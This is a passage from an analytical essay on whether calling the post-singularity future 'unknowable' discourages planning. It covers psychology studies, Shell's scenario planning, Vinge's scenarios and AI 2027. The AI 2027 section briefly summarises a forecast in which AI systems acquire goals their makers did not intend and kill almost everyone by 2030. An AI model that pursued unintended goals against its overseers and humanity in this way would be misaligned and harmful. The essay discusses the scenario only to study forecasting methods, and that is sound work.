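People may also avoid a subject because they feel they can do nothing about it. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, the psychologists Shepherd and Kay (2012) proposed that this happens in stages. People who find an issue too complicated feel helpless, and therefore dependent on the government to deal with it. Because depending on someone incompetent is uncomfortable, they come to trust the government more. They then avoid information that might undermine that trust, and so remain ignorant.

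Their fifth study tested the whole sequence. In the spring of 2010, during the recovery from a recession, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complicated description of how the economy works. They then ticked which of 18 things, such as growing vegetables or walking other people's dogs, they could do to get themselves through the downturn. Those who had read the complicated description ticked about five, while the others ticked about seven. They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more to manage the economy (an average of 4.9 against 3.7 on a nine-point scale), and had a stronger wish to avoid hearing about economic issues (3.1 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale). The effect on trust seems odd, because a more complicated economy ought to be harder for a government to manage.

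Boredom doesn't explain the pattern very well. In another study, 197 Americans read one of the two descriptions and then rated how much they would like to read various articles, believing that their ratings would affect which one they got. Among those who said the recession affected them directly, the complicated description reduced interest in articles with gloomy or vague titles but not in those with cheerful ones. Among those less affected, it increased interest in the gloomy articles.

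The distance of the threat also seems to matter. Shepherd and Kay asked 163 Americans how complicated they found the management of energy resources, then told some that the country had 40 years of recoverable oil left and others that it had 240. Among those told 40 years, people who found the subject more complicated were keener to avoid learning about it. There was no significant relationship among those told 240 years. This makes it harder to apply the theory to long-range thinking in general. The theory might apply to people who expect a singularity within their lifetimes, but this study gives no reason to think that complexity discourages people from thinking about events centuries away.

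The evidence is not very strong. Two of the five studies used fewer than 50 students each, and several of the main results barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the oil study, the researchers measured how complicated people found the subject rather than varying it, so some other trait could explain the link. All five studies recorded reactions in a single sitting, so they are weak evidence of how people behave over a year.

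An unknowable subject also differs from a complicated one. Someone who can't follow economics can assume that officials understand it. If nobody can know anything about the aftermath, there is no expert to trust, so people would presumably lose the comfort of deferring to authority. They may find that comfort in another form, as when Yudkowsky in 1998 left the question of what was good to superintelligences that did not yet exist, though he was not avoiding the subject.

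Uncertainty can make people more willing to act. *The future that may (or may not) come*, by the psychologist Thomas Morton and colleagues (summarised by TABLE, 2011), reports two studies of climate messages, with 88 and 120 participants. Greater uncertainty weakened people's intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways when a message emphasised possible losses, but strengthened them when it emphasised that the losses might not happen. In the second study, these effects depended on efficacy, the feeling that one's actions can make a difference.

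So uncertainty could push people in either direction. The word "unknowable" might discourage people more, because someone who thinks nobody can tell whether an act will help or harm has little reason to feel effective. This is probably the best psychological argument for the critics' claim, but it is an extrapolation. Morton and colleagues varied how uncertain the forecasts were and did not tell anyone that forecasting was impossible. They also measured people's intentions, which often differ from their actions.

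### No future, abundance and an unknowable future

In the 1980s many Americans feared that there would be no future to plan for. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans polled by Gallup put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher. By 1989, 29% did. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to examine whether such fears affected how much people saved. Respondents who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be saving money rather than drawing down their savings. Greater fear was also associated with less favourable changes in saving and weaker plans to save. The relationship remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

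This is a correlation across people, so an unmeasured trait, such as a gloomy temperament, might have caused both the fear and the lack of savings. But Russett and Slemrod say their results are broadly consistent with other evidence on how saving and fear of war vary over time and between countries. It would also make sense for fear to reduce saving, since people who don't expect to reach retirement have no reason to save for it.

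That reasoning depends on a definite and terrible prediction, not on the future being unknowable. A person might also stop saving because they expect machines to soon give everyone whatever they want. Both people are acting sensibly on a view of the aftermath, so neither is an example of what the critics complained about.

A small calculation shows how these beliefs differ. Suppose someone has 100 units to divide between spending now and saving for later. Savings earn no interest, and she gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of her spending, whether it happens now or later. (In economists' terms, her utility is the logarithm of what she spends.) If she saves *s* units, lives to enjoy them with probability *p* and has no other income later, she should choose *s* to maximise

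ln(100 − *s*) + *p* × ln(*s*).

The best choice is *s* = 100*p*/(1 + *p*). If she is sure to survive, she saves half her money. If she gives herself only a 50% chance, she saves a third. With other income in the later period, a similar calculation gives the remaining results:

| What she expects later | Best amount to save |
|---|---|
| Certain survival, no other income | 50 |
| A 50% chance of survival, no other income | 33 |
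| Certain survival, income of 1,000 | 0 |
| Certain survival, income of 500 | 0 |
| Certain survival, income equally likely to be 0 or 1,000 | 34 |

The last two rows have the same average income, but she saves nothing when that income is certain and 34 units when it depends on a coin toss. The uncertainty gives her a reason to save because she might end up poor. Economists call this precautionary saving. A coin toss between two known incomes involves far less uncertainty than an unknowable future. If she could assign no probabilities, the calculation would give no answer, which is different from a recommendation to save nothing.

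The table also shows why behaviour alone can mislead. The woman who fears death and the woman who can't tell whether she will be rich or poor save almost the same amount, so an observer who saw only their savings couldn't tell which was which.

Reports that people have changed their plans because of AI need similar care. Someone who stops paying into a pension may expect extinction, abundance or something she can't picture, and only the last could support the complaint. A student who switches from translation to nursing because he expects machines to do the translating is still planning ahead, based on a forecast. Someone else may leave university because the fees are too high but mention AI because it sounds like a better reason. A survey that only counted people who said AI had changed their plans would group all these cases together. Testing the complaint would require asking people what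 they expected and how sure they were, then finding out whether those who called the future unknowable had changed their plans more than people who otherwise shared their expectations.

### Where imagination runs out

People may fail to think far ahead because they can't imagine the distant future. For *Cognitive representations of the future* (2006), Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. When respondents heard the word "future", they thought of a time 15 years away on average, with a median of 10 years. Their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years.

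In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected the singularity in 12 to 37 years. An ordinary person's ability to imagine the future would have ended at roughly that distance, whether or not they had heard of the singularity. A short horizon is therefore weak evidence that the idea of a singularity has an effect, though the idea may still have one. Brand claimed that horizons had been getting shorter. Testing that would require asking the same question over many years, preferably of both people who had heard of the idea and people who had not.

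People can evidently have strong expectations about a period they can't picture. About 45% of the survey's respondents believed that humankind will become extinct, and most were optimistic about the near term but more pessimistic about the longer term. They also thought less about the future than about the present, but worried more about the future. The survey provides no evidence that their expectations were well founded.

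Respondents who thought about the future more also tended to imagine it more clearly and to be more optimistic about it. Clear images may encourage people to think about the future, or thinking about it may make the images clearer, and the correlation doesn't show which. In a second paper, Tonn and Conrad (2007) suggested that training people to imagine possible futures could give them the confidence to think about the future more and worry about it less. A trial of this training could test whether clearer images lead people to think about the future more.

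Worry seems to have a more complicated effect than the critics allowed for. Tonn and Conrad found that people who worried about major issues such as global warming tended to think more about the future. This seems to conflict with Shepherd and Kay's finding that people avoid alarming news about things they don't understand, though both could be right if those who worried about global warming felt they understood it. Tonn and Conrad also used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach and willing to answer. People who volunteer for a long questionnaire about the future are probably more interested in it than most, so the true average horizon could be even shorter.

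The Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don't Think about the Future* (2017) also found widespread neglect, in a larger online survey of more than 2,800 American adults. Most people think every day about what will happen a month from now, but much less often about what will happen in five, ten or thirty years. More than half said they rarely or never think about the "far future". Most Americans have surely never heard Vinge's argument.

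### Neglect that comes before the excuse

If people neglect the distant future anyway, they may call it unpredictable because they have already decided not to think about it. The neglect would then cause the belief, which is the reverse of what the critics claim.

Climate policy is a plausible example. *When, not if* (Lewandowsky and Ballard, 2014) points out that greater scientific uncertainty about the climate can mean greater risk, which is a reason to cut emissions sooner. Yet people in politics and public debate often cite uncertainty as a reason to wait. Suppose, for example, that damage grows with the square of the warming. Three degrees of warming would then cause 9 units of damage. If the warming is equally likely to be one degree or five, the average is still three degrees, but the expected damage is (1 + 25)/2 = 13 units. The less certain forecast therefore strengthens the case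 for acting, even though waiting is more convenient.

This suggests that some people want to delay and find a justification afterwards. It doesn't prove it, because people can easily make the mistake in good faith. An excuse can also do harm. A person who feels slightly guilty about ignoring the future may eventually look into it, unless somebody provides a respectable reason not to. In that case, the claim that the future is unknowable would prolong neglect that had already begun.

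The direct test would help separate these possibilities. If people use unpredictability only as an excuse, those who read that the aftermath is unknowable should plan about as much as those who read that it is uncertain, because people in either group who didn't want to plan would find some reason not to. If the claim discourages people who would otherwise have been willing to plan, the first group should plan less. An excuse might still take effect too slowly to be detected in a single session, so the researchers would have to test the same people again months later.

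Critics who say the idea of a singularity stops thought also have to explain why it has inspired so much thinking. It inspired Vinge's own novels, Stross's *Accelerando* and Broderick's book about the Spike. Sterling thought that many believers were complacent, but he still called the singularity a rich idea for fiction, where he thought it better to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate".

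Bruce Sterling's 2004 talk on the singularity is a good counterexample to the idea that calling an event unpredictable stops people thinking ahead. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, it is "formally unthinkable" to characterise reality after a singularity, but Sterling suggested some things people could probably be sure of. Those living in it wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything, would find most of it banal, and would still die. There would be several singularities on different schedules, and they would keep coming. He also considered ways humanity might slow one down, though most were probably not serious. Scientists could give their highest honours for restraint instead of for dangerous discoveries. Commerce could ruin the prestige of science, or the destruction of a few cities could lead to a world government that hunted down the technologists responsible.

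This fiction shows that some people can still think about a future that has been declared unknowable. The critics could still be right that such a declaration discourages many people. Novelists are unusual, and an idea that excites them could discourage a far larger number of readers. A story about uploaded minds is also not a plan, and may leave its readers no better prepared. No one can know how many books people would have written if Vinge had called the aftermath hard to predict instead of unknowable.

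Calling an event unpredictable may also change what people think about without reducing how much they think. Vinge, for example, drew his long-range charts only for futures without a singularity. A survey that measured only how far ahead people look would miss this change.

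## Scenario planning as a remedy

People can ask what they would do if something happened even when they can't predict whether it will. A couple planning an outdoor wedding, for example, can price a tent in case of rain, find out how late they can cancel it, and check the forecast two days before.

In scenario planning, planners write several contrasting accounts of how the future could go, test their plans against each one, and watch for signs of which is unfolding. Each scenario is internally consistent and is offered as a possibility, not a forecast. Unpredictability is a reason to plan this way, because someone who knew what was coming would need only one plan. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, give a similar reason for preferring scenarios to projections, which is that unprecedented things can happen and people who study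 only the past may fail to consider them.

### Kahn and the unthinkable

Scenario planning owes a lot to Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute. In 1960 he published a book about how to make thermonuclear war less likely and how to cope with one if it happened. Many critics argued that nobody should have written such a book, without addressing whether he was right. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962), the abridged opening of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, sorts their objections into three: that nobody should think about nuclear war in detail, that only the government should do so, and in secret, and that people outside government who do so should keep their results from the public.

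These critics called nuclear war unthinkable because it was horrible, whereas Vinge called the aftermath of the singularity unknowable. But Kahn saw some of the same effects that Sandberg complained about more than thirty years later. He wrote that people who assume the worst is inevitable become defeatist and prepare too little because preparing seems useless.

The most serious charge was that thinking about nuclear war in detail makes planners callous and indifferent, which would make war easier to accept. Kahn replied that governments already had the weapons and would face these questions whether or not anyone had studied them. He compared the analyst to a surgeon, whom nobody wants to distract with photographs of the patient's children. Some critics also thought rational planning was useless because irrational leaders dominate the subject. Kahn answered that an engineer can rationally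 design a safe asylum even though the inmates are irrational.

He conceded that it is often better not to think about something bad if thinking will not improve it. His case for studying nuclear war therefore depended on people being able to reduce the danger, just as the case for studying the aftermath of a singularity does.

Kahn's comparison of the analyst to a surgeon defends the analyst's manner, but it doesn't show that the analysis leaves leaders as cautious as before. Suppose a leader believes that a war would kill 100 million people and accepts a 1% chance of war in a crisis, an expected loss of 1 million lives. A planner then shows that shelters would reduce the deaths to 40 million. If the leader responds by accepting a 3% chance of war, the expected loss rises to 1.2 million. Neither Kahn nor his critics gave evidence on whether leaders react this way.

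Kahn's opponents had other complaints that apply to scenarios generally. In The Spectator's *AGONISING MISAPPRAISAL*, a reviewer of the 1960 book did not object to Kahn's motives, but said he had built extensive calculations on shaky assumptions and hidden their weakness behind charts and technical terms. A scenario can also be consistent and detailed yet assume something that nobody could bring about. For example, Shuttleworth, in *Closed System*, mocked the claim that civil defence could prevent total devastation by pointing out that casualties would also be very low if everyone first moved to the Moon.

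Kahn's style also worked against him. He saw no reason to discuss war with awe, and wrote that "One does not do research in a cathedral." A later reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that his loose vocabulary made him seem callous when he was probably only trying to be unemotional, and that his naive political judgements made it easy for critics to dismiss his sharp analysis of strategy. Someone who wants people to consider an unwelcome future has to persuade them to listen as well as get the analysis right. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell faced this problem ten years later.

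### Shell before the oil shock

Pierre Wack, who led the group, wrote about it in two articles for the Harvard Business Review. According to one of them, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (Wack, 1985), Shell had adopted a planning system in 1965 that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Wack was working for Shell's French company when he and his colleagues became interested in Kahn's scenarios and tried writing their own. They combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios. Each scenario suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, so managers were no nearer to a decision.

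Wack concluded that planners had to separate what was uncertain from what events had already determined. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, people downstream can be sure that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days after that.

His group found something similar in the oil market, in the interests of the producing countries. No country had both ample reserves and a pressing need for all the money its oil could bring in. Saudi Arabia, for example, would earn more than it could usefully spend if it met the expected demand, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. The planners inferred that producers would restrict output and that prices would rise sharply. They reasoned from what the main actors wanted, much as Bostrom later proposed to do for a superintelligence, but they could study the interests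 of the governments involved.

In September 1972 Wack's group presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top managers. The first contained a major disruption of the oil supply in 1975, when an important price agreement was due for renegotiation. The second contained no disruption, and the group designed it to show how much luck that would take. One of its scenarios required three miracles. First, explorers would have to find enormous reserves in every oil province at once, although Shell's own specialists put the chance at only 30% for each. (With four independent provinces, the chance of finding them in all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.) Second, producers would have to pump as much as consumers wanted. Third, there would have to be no war or accident that interrupted supplies, because there would be no spare capacity.

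The presentations went well, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He decided that his job was to change the picture of the world that managers used to make decisions, rather than to produce a good document. His 1973 scenarios treated the disruption, which he called "the rapids", as the standard expectation. He added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and fifteen years, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. The Arab oil embargo came that October, about two years ahead of his original date, and convinced the managers who still had doubts.

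Shell (2013) claims that its scenarios brought gains of billions of dollars by leading the company to sell refineries and other installations or not to replace them. The claim is hard to check because Shell is judging its own success, and nobody knows what its managers would have done without the scenarios.

There are also reasons to doubt that scenario planning produced the warning. By Wack's own account, Shell's studies had already found, before it adopted the method, that the oil market would switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* also mentions a study by Shell's rival BP that forecast a deliberate restriction of supply by the oil-exporting countries. Scenario planning probably contributed more by getting managers to take the warning seriously than by producing it. Harvard Business Review (2013) similarly argues that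 scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future.

According to the historical study *Ghost in a Shell*, fear of new state regulation made scenarios attractive to Shell's managers, who wanted to project a virtuous image of the company and present promising futures for oil. The scenarios could have served these aims and still improved Shell's decisions. But readers of any organisation's scenarios should ask which futures it wants them to believe in.

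strategy+business reports, however, that most companies that create scenarios struggle to make effective decisions based on them. Wack's second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, opens with a well-known futurist presenting six scenarios and asking for Wack's opinion. Wack first called the work beautifully written, if complex, but when pressed admitted that it was impenetrable and that managers wouldn't know what to do with it.

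### The steps, applied to the singularity

In a talk to computer specialists, Vinge (2005) recommended scenario planning to anyone thinking about the future of technology. He warned against trend extrapolations, however sophisticated, and against any "single grand projection". He advised his audience to work out a variety of credible scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each. As an example, he mentioned oil prices and the founders of Global Business Network, a consultancy that former Shell planners helped to start. Brand, who complained that people had come to treat the coming decades as unknowable, was another of its founders. Vinge admitted that the approach would miss some surprises, but hoped it would leave people more flexible than relying entirely on one vision.

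The first step is to choose a decision for the scenarios to inform, because scenarios unrelated to any decision tend to resemble the ones Wack found impenetrable. Suppose that in 2005 a government has money for a ten-year programme and wants to know whether the possibility of a singularity should affect how it spends the money.

The second step is to list the driving forces, which here include improvements in computer hardware, people's ability to write software that exploits it, military rivalry, and research that joins people more closely to machines. The third is to pick the critical uncertainties, those that matter most to the decision and nobody can resolve in advance. In the 1998 exchange, Mitchell Porter suggested doing this systematically by collecting every available scenario about the singularity, including those in which it doesn't happen, and turning each assumption on which they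 differ into a question. Each question becomes one axis of a matrix, and each cell is a possible set of answers. An empty cell is a type of scenario that nobody has yet developed.

Porter's matrix is a good way to find neglected possibilities, but it grows quickly. Ten questions with two answers each give 1,024 cells, and with three answers each they give 59,049. Even without the cells that make no sense, such as one in which superhuman intelligence never arrives but the transition to it is fast, there would be far too many for anyone to write up. Vinge found the matrix attractive for a subject like the singularity and remarked that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell. He also noted that some scenario work gains power by concentrating on three or four scenarios and a few wild cards.

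The fourth step is to write the scenarios. Three will do for this example:

- No singularity. Software fails to keep up with hardware, and nobody ever builds a mind equal to a human one.
- Slow transition. Superhuman intelligence emerges over a period of years, and people can follow much of what is happening.
- Fast transition. It emerges in perhaps less than 100 hours and without obvious warning.

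Each scenario needs an account of how it could come about. For the first, Vinge offered "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he did not claim was true. It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software, *E*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*:

*E* = *k* × log *H*.

If hardware power doubles every two years, *E* rises by the same fixed amount each time, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only steady progress in what computers can do. For the fast transition, he imagined two states that each believe final victory will go to whoever first achieves superhuman intelligence. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the last hours of the race both take enormous risks.

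The fifth step is to test possible plans against each scenario. Vinge's writings suggest several, and a rough assessment of three might look like this:

| Plan | No singularity | Slow transition | Fast transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund public research on using computers to amplify human intelligence | Better tools for ordinary work | Researchers can keep up with events and guide them | Little help once it starts |
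| Seek an agreement between rival states not to race for superhuman machines | Some reduction in tension | More time for precautions | Removes one likely cause |
| Preserve skills and equipment that work without microchips | Useful if computers fail on a large scale | Cheap insurance | No obvious use |

The agreement does some good in all three columns, although no plan is best in every one. A government might therefore choose the agreement even if it has no idea which scenario is most likely. (Robust decision making, a more formal technique, uses computers to run this kind of test on many scenarios.) The entries are only judgements, and someone who thought states would cheat on the agreement might reasonably reverse the second row.

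Vinge did something similar in his 2007 talk about futures without a singularity. All of them begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which large software projects keep failing until there is little demand for better hardware. He then described three ways the next tens of thousands of years might go. In "A Return to MADness", nations again threaten one another with mutually assured destruction, and one day they carry out the threat. In "The Golden Age", people become wiser and better educated, and the population settles at around 3 billion, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary. In "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge found much more plausible than the Golden Age, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers.

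He drew two policies from these. Research on prolonging youthful life would give people a personal stake in the coming centuries, and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth could survive a disaster that destroyed civilisation here. He thought the settlements would first require at least a tenfold cut in the cost of reaching orbit, which was then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram.

### What counts as an early sign

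The last step is to name signs that would show which scenario is unfolding. Vinge suggested several in 1998. He would bet against a singularity if people went on building software by conventional engineering and big projects kept failing. He would expect one if the most powerful systems came to depend on methods more like biology than engineering, if the most effective research groups no longer had serious shortages of skilled people, or if technology caused lasting unemployment rather than just moving jobs between industries.

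An event is a good sign of which scenario is unfolding only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Vinge recognised this when he pointed out that some software disasters would happen even on the way to a singularity. Suppose someone thinks a singularity and no singularity are equally likely. She gives a string of software disasters a probability of 0.9 if there will be no singularity and 0.7 if there will be one. Seeing the disasters should raise her probability of no singularity only from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. If she gives biological methods a 0.8 probability of taking over before a singularity and only 0.1 otherwise, seeing them take over should raise her probability of a singularity from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89.

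That second sign has arguably appeared, since today's leading AI systems are huge neural networks that engineers train rather than program step by step. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on the two probabilities, which Vinge judged by intuition in a part of his reply he called errant speculation. Someone who thought in 1998 that trained networks would arrive in either case, and that their progress would then level off, would learn little from their success.

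Watching for signs is also least useful in the most dangerous scenario, a fast transition. In another talk, Vinge (2005) compared the warning signs of such a transition to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought the event might be beyond any rational planning. By contrast, an oil company can survive a bad year, so Shell's managers could wait for more evidence, and most of them did.

### How stories change people's estimates

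Scenarios could encourage people to think ahead but also mislead them about what is likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that political experts who worked through scenario exercises came to rate many different outcomes as more likely. Some of these outcomes excluded one another, so the experts' probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among flexible, self-critical thinkers, whom he called foxes and who were usually the better forecasters. People who are good at imagining alternatives seem especially easy to persuade with a detailed scenario.

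Psychologists call splitting a possibility into more specific versions "unpacking". Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that superhuman intelligence will arrive by 2050 and a 90% chance that it won't. She then considers each of Vinge's four routes separately, from computers that wake up to biological improvement of the brain. Each seems to deserve at least 5%, so she raises the total for arrival to 20%. If she doesn't reconsider the 90%, her probabilities now add up to 110%.

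Her estimate may rise because the list reminds her of a route she had forgotten, in which case the higher figure could be an improvement. But people also judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can imagine it, and a description makes it easier to imagine. A story in which each event seems to lead naturally to the next also feels convincing, although every extra event makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

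One safeguard is to unpack every alternative in equal detail and then make the probabilities add up to 100%. In this example, she would also have to consider separately the ways superhuman intelligence could fail to arrive, such as war, a ban, or software that stops improving.

Other experiments have been more favourable to scenario planning. Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, reported in 1993 that working with scenarios led management students to give wider ranges for quantities they were unsure about. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. He argued that the method uses one bias to correct another, since people's readiness to believe a detailed story makes them consider possibilities they would otherwise dismiss. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning made participants less influenced by how a problem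 was worded, and led to better decisions than traditional strategy tools did.

Tetlock and Schoemaker may have observed much the same change in people's thinking. Reading a few scenarios might lower someone's confidence that the future will resemble the past from 99% to 90%. That improves her judgment if she was overconfident and worsens it if she wasn't. It is hard to tell which has happened on a subject like the singularity, which has no past cases to check against. The experiments also dealt with ordinary business and political questions, so they don't show whether scenarios help people who believe that a future is unknowable.

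### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is the best-known recent scenario about superhuman AI. It tells one story in great detail, in which AI systems take over AI research at a fictional American company, become far more capable than people during 2027, and turn out to have goals their makers did not intend. A committee then has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, it keeps racing against China, and the AI systems have killed almost everyone by 2030. In the other, it slows down, and the American systems end up acting in humanity's interest.

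Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people had said machines might take over, but few had worked out what that would look like. He said a concrete story would give others something to disagree with and build on. It would also reach more readers than an abstract argument and feel more real to them, so the writers had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite several drafts to make them more engaging.

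Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to choose what they thought most likely for the big questions, but had to make specific guesses about the rest. For example, they picked one set of goals for the machines that they gave a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Always choosing the most likely event would also have made the story too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. In retrospect, Lifland thought they should perhaps have included more surprises.

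The date in the title shows how a scenario can become hard to revise. When the writers began, 2027 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast. His forecast had moved somewhat later by the time they published, but they kept the date because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting. They still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but readers who took it as the team's median forecast would have been mistaken.

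A detailed story has the advantage that people can check it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its first months with what had happened. They concluded that progress on the measures they could put numbers on had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. Some of the comparisons were these:

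| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among US companies |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, about a fifth of the expected gain. The overall figure depends on how such results are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Across the individual predictions, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They also admitted that some predictions were easy to get right because they described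 things that were already true when the story came out.

They used the result to revise their expectations. If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the rapid change that the story places in 2027 would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. This is a reasonable use of a scenario, and similar to watching for Vinge's symptoms. But multiplying the story's dates by a single factor assumes that events are following the same course at a different speed. The two men checked this assumption only in a general way, and they were evaluating their own work.

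Someone else graded an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021. According to *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), 7 of its 9 predictions for 2022 were completely correct (78%), as were 5 of 10 for 2023 (50%) and 7 of 16 for 2024 (44%). One person's grades for 35 predictions are weak evidence, but the gradual decline looks more like Hanson's fog than Vinge's wall. Neither set of grades covers the period after superhuman machines arrive, which is when the unknowability claim applies.

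### One story or several

Vinge would presumably have seen *AI 2027* as close to the single grand projection he warned against. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (Vinge, 2012), a talk at a singularity conference, he again urged people to think in many scenarios, including the most extreme ones they could believe. Readers of a single vivid story may spend their time deciding whether it is right and neglect futures in which the important questions are different. For example, a reader who expects a race between an American company and China may not ask what would happen if dozens of groups reached the same point at the same time. The results Tetlock reported make this a reasonable worry, though he did not study *AI 2027* or its readers.

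Kokotajlo and Lifland called the story "highly uncertain" when they announced it, and Lifland said the writers added the second ending partly so that readers wouldn't think them more confident than they were. The writers also tried for some time to describe a future in which people slowed down for much longer than a few months, but could not make the politics seem realistic. This suggested to them that a long pause would be hard to achieve. Their difficulty may equally have reflected the limits of what they could imagine, which is a risk for anyone who treats a failure to write a scenario as evidence.

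*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, an independent European institute, contains five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them by two uncertainties, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control the most advanced systems. This is a small version of Porter's matrix. A government that reads all five scenarios can look for policies that help in several of them. *AI 2027* is less useful for this because its two endings share the same first two and a half years.

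Breadth also has drawbacks, since ten endings are harder to remember than two and nobody can work them all out in as much detail. The Centre for Future Generations consulted outside experts but also exchanged ideas informally with existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so the exercises are less independent than they look. If both teams missed the same possibility, having more scenarios would not reveal it.

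One of the five, "The Plateau", shows how preparing for several scenarios can help even when some turn out to be wrong. In the Centre for Future Generations' summary, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and models still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades suggest that AI did not stall in 2025, though it progressed more slowly than in their own story. A planner who had prepared for all five could give this one less weight and keep the rest of the work, whereas one who had prepared only for a plateau would have to start again.

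The AI Futures Project has since moved closer to the question that scenario planners ask. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is about how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development. Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Readers who think it unlikely to happen can still judge whether it would work and whether they would want it.

### Whom the method can reach

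Scenario planning can help people, such as Nielsen's defeatists, who have stopped thinking ahead because they believe planning requires a forecast. A planner can agree with them that no forecast will narrow down the possibilities and still ask which would be worst and what might prevent it.

Scenario planning has less to offer someone who accepts the strong unknowability claim. To test a plan against a scenario, people have to judge how the plan would turn out if the scenario came true. The table of plans above, for instance, is based on the assumption that an agreement between states would reduce the danger of a fast transition. Someone who believes that nothing can be known about the aftermath can reply that avoiding the fast transition might make the aftermath better or worse. Writing more scenarios does not answer this objection, because she could raise it against each of them.

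Shell's experience suggests that a more ordinary resistance is also hard to overcome. Wack found that managers tend to reject scenarios out of hand if all of them seem alien, so he always included one that matched their expectations, even though such futures rarely come to pass. His other scenarios still concerned prices, tankers and refineries, which his audience understood. A planner describing life among superhuman minds has much less familiar material to work with. Even at Shell, with years of effort and the support of top management, most decision centres did not act until the embargo began.

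Vinge's own work shows the limits of scenario planning for someone who believes the singularity blocks prediction. He used scenarios from at least 1998 to 2012 and recommended them to others, but in 2012 he still held that the post-singularity world would be unintelligible. Most of his scenarios described routes to a singularity or futures without one. When he discussed software after the singularity, he called the discussion fantasy and compared himself to a tadpole speculating on how to manage wetlands.

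Yet in 2007 he wrote that space settlements would probably be important in singularity scenarios too, although "embedded in inconceivabilities". He had found a plan that seemed worth pursuing whether or not a singularity happened, even though he could not picture the world after one. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, but it is the kind of result one hopes to get from scenario planning.

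An experiment could show whether others respond the same way. Researchers could find people who say the aftermath of a singularity is unknowable, ask half of them to spend an hour testing plans against several scenarios, and see whether that half then prepares for the aftermath more readily than the other. If so, scenario planning would have worked for some of the people Hanson and Bostrom were worried about. Volunteers for the existing experiments may differ from these people, because they had already agreed to spend an afternoon thinking about the future.

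## Long-horizon analysis as a remedy

Scenario planners seldom look very far ahead. The Institute for the Future says most of its work covers the next 10 to 20 years, with an occasional project covering 50 or 100. Long-horizon analysis means judging present choices by their effects over decades, centuries or longer. It may help even people who think they can't see past an event they expect in their lifetimes, because some of its methods don't need a forecast and others are used to identify what could survive the event.

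### A clock for the shrinking future

Danny Hillis, an American computer designer, treated short horizons as a cultural problem. In a 1993 note that the Long Now Foundation reproduces, he recalled that people talked about what would happen by the year 2000 when he was a child and still did thirty years later. He wrote that the future had been "shrinking by one year per year" for his entire life.

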